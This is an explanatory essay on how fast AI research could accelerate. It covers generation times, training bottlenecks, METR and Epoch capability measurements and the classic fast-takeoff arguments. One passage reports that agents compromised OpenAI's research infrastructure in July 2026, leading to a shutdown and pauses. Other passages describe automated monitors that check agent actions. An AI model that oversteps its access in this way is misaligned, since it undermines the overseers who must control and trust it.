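Take a generation with four months of research followed by two months of training. The table shows how its length falls as research speeds up, and what would happen if training took only half a month.

| Speed of research | Generation with two months of training | Generation with half a month of training |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| 2 times | 4 months | 2.5 months |
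| 4 times | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 12 times | 2.3 months | 0.8 months |
| 100 times | 2.04 months | 0.54 months |
| Unlimited | 2 months | 0.5 months |

However fast the researchers become, the generation can shrink at most threefold if training takes two months, or ninefold if it takes half a month. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

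Estimates of how much faster researchers now work vary widely. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR later spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a November 2026 account of the findings,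 reports that users of the best internal model put the figure at about twelve times on average.

For the laboratory with two months of training, speedups of two, four and twelve times give generations of 4, 3 and 2.3 months. Going from four times to twelve saves only about 20 days. The actual saving may be even smaller, because an employee who runs many agents in parallel can get far more done without finishing any one project much sooner.

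The laboratory could also use its faster research to get more out of each generation. Suppose that four months of research at human speed raises capability by 25%, and that research then becomes ten times as fast. The laboratory could do the same research in 12 days, finish a generation in 2.4 months, and multiply capability by 1.75 in six months. Or it could keep researching for four months, do forty months' worth of work, and put all the results into one training run. If each four months' worth still multiplied capability by 1.25, that single generation would multiply capability by 9.3.

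The longer generation does much better under these assumptions, but the assumptions favour it. Forty months of ideas would have to work together without being tried on a new model along the way, and none of the work could get harder. Still, the example shows that the threefold limit applies to the length of a generation, not to growth.

Both plans also treat research as pure labour, but researchers spend part of their time waiting for experiments. An experiment that occupies all of a laboratory's machines for a day takes a day no matter who designed it, and thirty of them take a month. If such experiments take up one of the four months of research, the fixed part of the generation is three months instead of two, and the generation can shrink by half at most. More machines would shorten the queue, but an experiment whose steps depend on one another cannot be split up indefinitely.

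OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) names computing power as a limit that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably since 2025, so the record cannot be attributed entirely to AI. Anthropic expects that if AI took over research completely, the pace would depend entirely on the available computing power and how quickly AI found more efficient methods.

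### Could training become shorter too?

Training does not have to take two or three months. Davidson points out that a laboratory can choose how to use an improvement in training efficiency. Normally it trains a more capable model with the same amount of computing. If efficiency doubles, it could instead train a model as capable as the previous one with half the computing, which takes half as long if the work can still be spread across all the machines.

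His analysis treats a generation as improving the software and then retraining the AI. Leaving out retraining, he estimates very roughly that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, the proportional growth rate doubles after 1/(p − 1) doublings of A, so five doublings correspond to a returns exponent p of 1.2.

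To double the pace of the whole cycle, the laboratory also has to halve its training time, which takes a sixth doubling of software. That corresponds to a returns exponent of about 1.17. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If a single doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would mean two were needed, and the acceleration would take twice as long.

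Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model. It starts just after a laboratory has trained the first AI that can do all AI research, in a run that took 100 days and 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. The laboratory then uses half of its computing to find better algorithms and half to train the same AI further. Better algorithms make the further training more effective, but at first this adds little to the total effective training, because the original 100 days still account for most of it. For comparison, a second version uses all the computing for research and applies every improvement immediately.

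The next table gives the number of months until software reaches infinity in these models.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining after a 100-day run | Retraining after a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take roughly three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. The delay is much larger than 20% because the spreadsheet combines training runs of today's length with research about ten times as fast as today's. The two-step analysis assumes that laboratories will have gradually shortened their training runs as research sped up. A sudden, unexpected automation of research would be closer to the spreadsheet's scenario.

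Davidson concludes that retraining will not stop software progress from accelerating. But he thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or unless laboratories can make large gains without retraining, for instance by improving prompts and tools or running models more efficiently.

Ord expects training time to stop falling at some minimum, a point he makes about a related scenario from Eth and Davidson in which each AI system slightly speeds up the training of the next. Davidson's note does not refute this, because neither of its models could reveal such a minimum. The two-step analysis lets the laboratory halve its training time without limit, and the spreadsheet applies each new algorithm to training immediately. Davidson's estimates therefore describe how much retraining would slow an explosion before training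 time reached any minimum.

The two-step analysis suggests that training runs might take a long time to shrink to even a modest floor. Cutting a three-month run to one week takes 3.7 halvings. At six software doublings per halving, that requires about 22 doublings, or an improvement of several million times, and software might reach its own limits before then. A laboratory could get there after only 3.7 doublings if it used all of its efficiency gains to shorten training and stopped making its models more capable.

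There is some evidence that AI can speed up training code. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Anthropic reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. A 52-fold speed-up would cut a two-month training run to little more than a day, but Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up. The gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and a laboratory's main training code probably leaves much less.

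### What developers measure

The developers' published figures mostly measure how much of the work AI does. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026 it added an R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

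Epoch AI divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. On this scale, Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, AI "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. It "collaborates" when it does large parts under close human direction, and it does at least that much in more than 90% of the work. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

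Anthropic based its index on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-produced work carries risks.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks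 that would take a human four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and they measure labour, not generation time. An automation index can give the same figure for generations of different lengths. Suppose AI takes over 80% of the research in the laboratory with four months of research and two of training. If AI does its share instantly, people need 0.8 months for the rest, so a generation takes 2.8 months. If AI works no faster than people would, a generation still takes six months.

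Agent hours are also a poor measure of how long a project takes. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked for a total of 800 hours on an open problem in AI safety, but they worked in parallel, so the project took less time than that. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the same problem, with worse results. We can't tell from these figures which project finished sooner.

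### Why release dates mislead

The time between model releases, which outsiders can see, can be longer than a generation of AI research, because a laboratory can use a model in its own research long before releasing it, or without releasing it at all. By Davidson's figures, one to two years passed between releases of leading models in 2025, although a training run took about three months. The Indian Express reports from METR's investigation that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released. METR attributes much of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to such internal models, which a count of releases would have missed.

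The time between finished training runs doesn't necessarily equal the generation time either. Anthropic could finish a model every month or two even if each one took much longer to develop, as in the laboratory whose six teams start a month apart. The three models might share a single pretraining run and differ only in later training. Releases can also come more often than generations, as when a company sells a large and a small version of the same model and neither helped build the other.

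Measuring a generation directly requires knowing when a system began contributing to research and when a successor built with its help began to do the same. Even a laboratory using its own records might find those dates hard to determine, because researchers adopt new systems gradually and for some tasks before others.

### Time that people add on purpose

Some of the time in a generation goes to checks that people choose to make. Before a new model helps build its successor, a laboratory may test it for dangerous abilities, review the code it writes, and check what its agents are doing. Some of these checks take almost no time. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and an automated monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out, usually within seconds.

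Human review takes longer, and Anthropic reports that it became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code. An automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past engineers and caused incidents on the company's website. Laboratories may therefore be able to shorten this part of the generation without making review worse, though an automated reviewer from the same family as the model that wrote the code could miss the same errors.

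Laboratories can also stop training altogether. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service where it ran training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it moved work on its Astra model to more secure environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

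According to OpenAI, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after the August restrictions, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the decline. The restrictions slowed one loop, but researchers moved most of the freed computing power to others. A pause that covers only the newest models may therefore delay the next generation by less than the length of the pause, if work on older models produces improvements that carry over.

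Required tests and pauses add a third term, P, to the length of a generation:

T = L/s + F + P.

A two-week wait adds about 8% to a six-month generation and about 25% to a two-month one, and it would triple the length of a one-week generation. A fixed wait in every generation therefore slows a laboratory proportionally more as its research speeds up, and no generation can be shorter than the wait, however much AI improves. A single pause, like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026, delays progress once but doesn't limit how short later generations can become.

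Ord says governments or companies could adopt restrictions such as enforced pauses at certain levels of capability and limits on how much capability may increase in a month. A laboratory that adopted them alone would risk falling behind its competitors. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. It also says that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change which developer was in the lead.

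Ord also suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI supports requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic wants other laboratories to publish figures like its index. Neither the index nor OpenAI's figures include a generation time.

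The length of a generation is not enough to predict how short it could become with faster research. If a two-month generation consists of six weeks of research and two weeks of training, faster research could cut it to two weeks. If it consists almost entirely of training, faster research would hardly shorten it. METR saw no significant bottlenecks at Anthropic that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders therefore cannot check which parts of a generation METR examined or how much time each takes.

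## What measured growth curves can and cannot show

Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for chess players. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one (leaving draws aside), and 800 points means a hundred to one. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players gives the odds that one beats the other. Papers that call this progress linear could therefore equally call it exponential.

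Suppose a program gains 50 Elo points a year on an opponent that never changes.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the lead grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially at 33% a year, and the chance of winning levels off just below 100%.

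### What changes with the unit

Let B be the natural logarithm of A. If A grows exponentially, with dA/dt = kA, then B grows linearly, with dB/dt = k. If A grows double-exponentially, B grows exponentially. Whether AI progress is exponential or super-exponential therefore depends on which measure of progress we choose.

Singular growth remains singular after this change of unit, because if A passes every finite level before the blow-up date, so does its logarithm. Two of the growth laws discussed earlier, A² and e^A, describe the same process in different units, because if a quantity follows the first law, its logarithm follows the second. The two curves look very different but become infinite on the same date.

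The returns exponent p changes with the unit too. If we measure capability by A² instead of A, an exponent of 1.2 becomes 1.1, and if we use √A, it becomes 1.4, so it stays above 1 in both cases. The generation time doesn't change, because it is a length of time.

Ord calls two measures "similar" if one grows without limit exactly when the other does. Elo and the odds of winning are similar in this sense, but neither is similar to the chance of winning, which cannot exceed 100%. In Hutter's chess example, perfect play has an intelligence of I = 1, and the best program at time t has an intelligence of t. It reaches perfection at t = 1 without any explosion. But on the scale 1/(1 − I), the same progress reaches infinity at t = 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since the last small improvement before perfect play is still small.

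Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from how they measure something. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that different coordinates removed it.

### How a time horizon could become infinite

METR's 50% time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, could have a singularity of this kind. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord compares it to the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe a machine's reliability.

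Suppose an AI agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. The risk starts at 1% an hour, and developers reduce it by a quarter of a percentage point each year.

| Year | Risk of failure per hour | 50% time horizon | Success on a ten-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 69 hours | 90.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 139 hours | 95.1% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 277 hours | 97.5% |
| 3.9 | 0.025% | 2,773 hours | 99.8% |
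| 4 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

The time horizon follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite at the end of year 4, although the developers have made only steady progress in reducing mistakes. METR's own estimates do not assume a constant risk per hour, but an infinite horizon would still mean only that a system never failed at the kinds of task METR tests. Ord notes that such a system might be uncreative, need far more examples than a person to learn something, or be unable to keep learning on the job. Another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. An infinite horizon also would not necessarily shorten the generation time, because it measures how long a task can be, not how quickly the system finishes it.

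### Faster or more intelligent?

Hutter distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If an agent speeds up while its surroundings do not, it has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, but limited information may restrict how much it can do. If only its surroundings speed up, the agent gets more information for each decision and less time to think about it. If extra computing power goes into running more agents, no single agent becomes more intelligent, though the group might.

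The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Walsh's 2016 argument that a dog would never beat a decent human chess player, however fast it could think. Hutter thinks the boundary between speed and intelligence is less clear. Many search and planning algorithms find better answers with more computing power, so a chess program plays better on a faster machine.

Software efficiency and the amount of code engineers merge per day are closer to measures of speed, while test scores are closer to measures of intelligence. Greater speed shortens the research part of a generation, but greater intelligence could also let a system find improvements it would otherwise never have found, however long it worked.

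### METR's series

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to how long the tasks took people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve predicts a 50% success rate. They found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

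METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon's doubling time is 196 days measured since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

The three periods overlap, so these figures could reflect steady acceleration or a single switch in 2024 from one constant growth rate to a faster one. With a single switch, the longer periods would still show longer doubling times because they include more of the slow years. Comparing pairs of models doesn't help much, because the result depends on the pair. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 that November, the horizon's doubling time is a little under four months. If we start from GPT-5 in August instead, it is about six months.

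In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. A 20% reduction for only the last model in a two-year series would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to 93. In a six-month series, it would lengthen it to about 105 days. The correction hardly affects the finding that growth sped up after 2024, but it makes any further change within a few months much harder to detect.

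METR's longest tasks take a person about 16 hours, and METR considers time-horizon estimates above that level unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's series is thus consistent with a new constant growth rate since 2024, but it cannot show whether the rate rose again in 2026.

### Epoch's series

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and the gap between them predicts the model's score, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts the result of their game. When models master the old benchmarks, adding harder ones can extend the scale.

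GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, Epoch reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. These estimates look more like one change to a faster constant rate than a rate that keeps rising.

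But whether the pace is constant again depends on the unit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines capability as e^ECI, so a steady gain of 14 ECI points a year is exponential growth in capability. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points, METR's time horizon rose 61-fold, and e^ECI rose about 32-billion-fold.

Neither series can show why capability rose. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al.) takes from Epoch's data that the ECI rises by about 15 points when training compute increases tenfold, and assumes that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. It cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which would add about 7 points a year, and that training compute grows four- to fivefold, which would add 9 or 10. Together, these come to slightly more than the observed rise. On these rough numbers, the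 index would rise this fast even if algorithmic progress were not speeding up, and a company could steepen the curve just by spending more on training.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that feedback sustains itself. In one of its simulations, feedback stays below the self-sustaining level throughout, yet AI reaches a chosen human-level mark 2.7 years sooner than in a 24-year scenario without feedback. Self-sustaining feedback can also be slow. If each small improvement leads to 1.1 further ones and each round takes half a year, the effect of an improvement takes at least 3.6 years to double, even with unlimited research effort. A feedback loop could therefore have passed the self-sustaining level without anyone seeing it in the ECI.

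### Curves that separate later

Suppose some measure of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability reaches about 310 times its starting level after one year and 81 million times after two, but it never becomes infinite. Ord describes the smooth version as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is super-exponential, but a double exponential eventually overtakes it. A researcher who assumes a power law would conclude from the same three months of data that growth is hyperbolic and has a blow-up date.

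The next table compares four curves. Each starts at 1 with a growth rate of 100% a year, and that rate is initially rising by 25 percentage points a year.

| How the growth rate changes | Year 1 | Year 1½ | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with p = 1.25 | 3.16 | 6.55 | 16 | 256 | infinite |
| The same until year 2, then constant | 3.16 | 6.55 | 16 | 118 | 874 |
| Rises exponentially (double exponential) | 3.11 | 6.17 | 13.4 | 87 | 966 |
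| Rises by 25 percentage points every year | 3.08 | 5.94 | 12.2 | 62 | 403 |

After 18 months, the highest curve is only about 10% above the lowest, a difference that an error the size of METR's correction could hide. An ordinary exponential with the same starting rate would have reached only 4.5 by then. The data could therefore show fairly early that growth was accelerating, but not which kind of acceleration it was.

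The first two rows are identical until year 2, so even better measurements could not distinguish them before then. The second row could describe a laboratory whose generations stop getting shorter in year 2. The integral test implies that we cannot determine from finite data whether there will be a singularity without assuming something about the rest of the curve. Ord still counts a measured returns exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it.

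Growth can also speed up for a while because AI is good at one part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two computing processes, both necessary. If each uses half the computing resources and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process came to need no resources at all, overall efficiency would only double. During the early gains, a researcher could easily mistake this temporary speedup for the start of lasting acceleration.

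### How strong is the feedback now?

Instead of extrapolating a curve, Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the feedback itself. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. In their model it can if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

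They set the first elasticity to 1, because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is 6.5, based on the relationship between computing power and the ECI. The second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point must increase research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did. Using e^ECI as the unit does not affect the result, because a different unit would raise one of the last two elasticities and lower the other by the same factor.

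To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff estimated for Claude Mythos Preview, each of the 16 points raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the threshold. The product of the three elasticities is then about 0.6, so one improvement leads to 0.6 of another, then 0.36, and so on. The total effect would be about two and a half times that of the original improvement, but the feedback would not sustain itself.

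The fourfold estimate is probably too high, and labour is only one part of research effort, so the true figure could be well below 9%. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the effect of each point had risen steadily from zero, it would have reached about 17% by the end, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the figure to be rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

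The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and the estimates they collect differ widely. The table uses their assumption that research inputs triple each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
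| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

The two lowest estimates cover only pretraining, while the highest covers all the methods that go into a model. Under the highest estimate, a 9% gain per point would already be enough. But if research inputs are now growing faster than threefold, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. Inputs may well be growing that fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

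More recent productivity figures could also change the answer. The twelvefold estimate that METR collected from users of Anthropic's best internal model would mean a gain of 17% per ECI point if that model were 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 13% if it were 20 points above. That figure is the users' own estimate of their output, not a measurement of research effort. In a July 2026 note (METR, 2026), two of the researchers who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They see no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks that might stop an acceleration, and cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

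Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports no sustained twofold acceleration. This is evidence against a very strong loop at present, but a twofold threshold would detect singular growth late, because under any power law with p above 1, the growth rate doubles exactly halfway to the blow-up date. The first of the four curves in the table blows up after four years, so its growth rate takes two years to double.

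Ramez Naam is also sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If newer models are no better at such tasks, the second elasticity must be small. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of AI and human research decisions at Anthropic that points the other way. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The two results come from different companies and tasks, and neither measures how much sooner a project finished.

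### Measuring gain and duration

Experiments could reduce some of this uncertainty. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that they are the best way to get better evidence on a question where experts disagree wildly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, to see how well one can replace the other. That would be expensive, so they propose using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. They also found no data on how much computing power laboratories' AI agents use for research, and want laboratories to publish it.

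These measurements would improve estimates for a continuous model, which has no generation time. To see how the steps are changing, researchers would also need the date of each generation and scores for successive systems on the same scale. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* lists the length of the development cycle among the things to measure, along with the share of each improvement that reaches the next system and how quickly further progress gets harder.

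Suppose a laboratory's generations take six months and each adds 7.5 ECI points, or 15 points a year. Two years later, its yearly gain has doubled to 30 points. It may now complete a generation every three months, each still adding 7.5 points, or it may still take six months per generation but add 15 points each time. The ECI alone might not distinguish these cases, and neither would a doubling time, but they lead to different forecasts. In the first case, if two of the three months go to training that cannot be shortened, faster research can raise the yearly gain to at most 45 points unless each generation also starts to add more. In the second, the yearly gain can keep rising as long as researchers find larger improvements.

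A record of past generations is also finite, so it cannot prove whether their length will approach zero. However, engineers can estimate a minimum time for each part of a generation, but not for a 15-point rise on an index.

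## What arguments for a fast takeoff need

In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to far superhuman in a short time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), reserves "fast" for minutes, hours or days and calls months or years "moderate", while others use "fast" for anything up to a year or so. On any of these definitions, the argument for a fast takeoff needs five premises, some about how much capability rises in a generation and others about how long a generation takes.

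| Premise | Concerns | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the research that improves AI | gain and duration | part of the work still needs people |
| Each generation is better at this research than the last | gain | more capable AI is no better at designing AI |
| The gains do not shrink too fast | gain | ideas get harder to find faster than research effort grows |
| Generations are short enough | duration | training, experiments or manufacturing take too long |
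| No ceiling comes early | gain | AI soon approaches the best that its hardware, algorithms or data allow |

Most of the well-known arguments concentrate on gain and treat duration briefly or leave it out.

### How many generations fit into a year

Chalmers assumes proportional gains, which give geometric growth from one system to the next, whether a generation takes a day or a century. To conclude that superintelligence would come "soon after" the first system above human level, he adds the premise that such systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. He takes "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

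The next table shows how short generations would have to be for capability to rise a hundredfold, his example of superintelligence, in one year.

| Gain per generation | Generations needed | Longest average generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 7 days |
| 25% | 21 | 17 days |
| 50% | 12 | 30 days |
| 100% | 7 | 52 days |
| 900% (tenfold growth) | 2 | 6 months |

With 10% gains and six-month generations, the same rise takes 24.5 years. Chalmers points out that his argument works if the gains stay proportional for enough generations to reach superintelligence, even if they don't stay proportional after that.

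Chalmers treats an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence as logically independent, but thinks they would work particularly well together. If each system in the four-year series were also 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the four years. He expects the laws of physics to stop such a process before then.

### Effort and resistance

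Bostrom's account has no generations. He sets the rate of improvement equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance:

dA/dt = O/R.

Here A is intelligence, O is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system, and R is the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. When the system works on improving itself, O rises with A. If O is proportional to A, the kind of growth depends on how R changes.

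| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/A | proportional to A² | infinite at a finite date |
| stays constant | proportional to A | exponential |
| rises as √A | proportional to √A | quadratic |
| rises in proportion to A | constant | linear |

Bostrom's main example has recalcitrance falling as 1/A. At first, people apply a constant effort and intelligence doubles every 18 months. The takeoff starts when the system contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else does. If A is measured in multiples of its level at that moment, the equation becomes

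dA/dt = cA(1 + A),

where c is (ln 2)/18 per month, the 1 in the brackets stands for the outside effort, and the A beside it stands for the system's own. As Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The whole climb to infinity takes as long as a single doubling took before.

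That deadline requires every improvement to take effect immediately. Suppose instead that the laboratory works in six-month generations and that outside effort alone would add 26% per generation, which keeps the original doubling time of 18 months. When the smooth curve becomes infinite, the laboratory has reached only 4.8 times its starting level. It reaches about 800 times that level after three years and about 170,000 times six months later.

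Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, lets recalcitrance rise with intelligence:

dA/dt = (a + bA)/(c + dA).

The constants are all positive, and c has a new meaning here. As A increases, the rate of improvement approaches b/d, so growth becomes linear. Benthall's reason is that a system might make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning this possibility, although Thorstad notes that Bostrom concedes diminishing returns for the digital emulation of human brains, one route to superintelligence.

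The constants in Benthall's model determine how much it slows a takeoff. If dA/dt = A/(0.9 + 0.1A), where capability A starts at 1 and time is in years, growth begins at 100% a year. Capability then rises tenfold in 3 years, compared with 2.3 years if recalcitrance stays constant. A hundredfold rise takes 14 years instead of 4.6, and a thousandfold rise takes 106 years instead of 6.9. A process that is linear in the long run can therefore begin with a fast tenfold rise. Benthall says his model is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

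Benthall also argues that a system has little room to improve its own predictions, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. Its calculations can at best be exact, and its hardware limits their speed. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without data, and it cannot get better data without interacting with the world. These limits apply to a system working in isolation, and Benthall does not estimate how far AI is from any of them. He accepts that a laboratory could help by buying hardware and collecting data, but expects an explosion to be unlikely if both become more expensive as the system improves.

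### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not supported their assumptions about growth. He considers it an extraordinary claim, needing extraordinary evidence, that exponential or hyperbolic growth will continue until AI is far beyond human intelligence. Chalmers defends proportional gains by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. Turing was only slightly better at designing machines, but that seems to have been enough for him to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

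Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from several fields. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He attributes the difficulty to the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too.

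Eth and Davidson agree that ideas get harder to find, but in their model an explosion fails only if the difficulty grows faster than the research workforce. Thorstad's example of Moore's law shows how much this condition matters. Keeping chips on that trend took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of transistor count, which suggests research returns, r, of about 5.

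Thorstad uses the same history to argue against Bostrom, who assumed constant effort. But correcting for the growth in effort changes little by itself. Recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for the effort needed per unit of improvement, still fell, roughly as 1/A^0.8 instead of 1/A. If research effort rose in proportion to hardware, the returns exponent p would be about 1.8 instead of 2, and growth would still be singular.

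Thorstad's other correction matters much more. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If research effort rose only with the logarithm of hardware, the same Moore's law figures would give growth slower than any exponential. The dispute therefore depends more on how much better AI becomes at research with more computing power or better algorithms than on whether ideas get harder to find.

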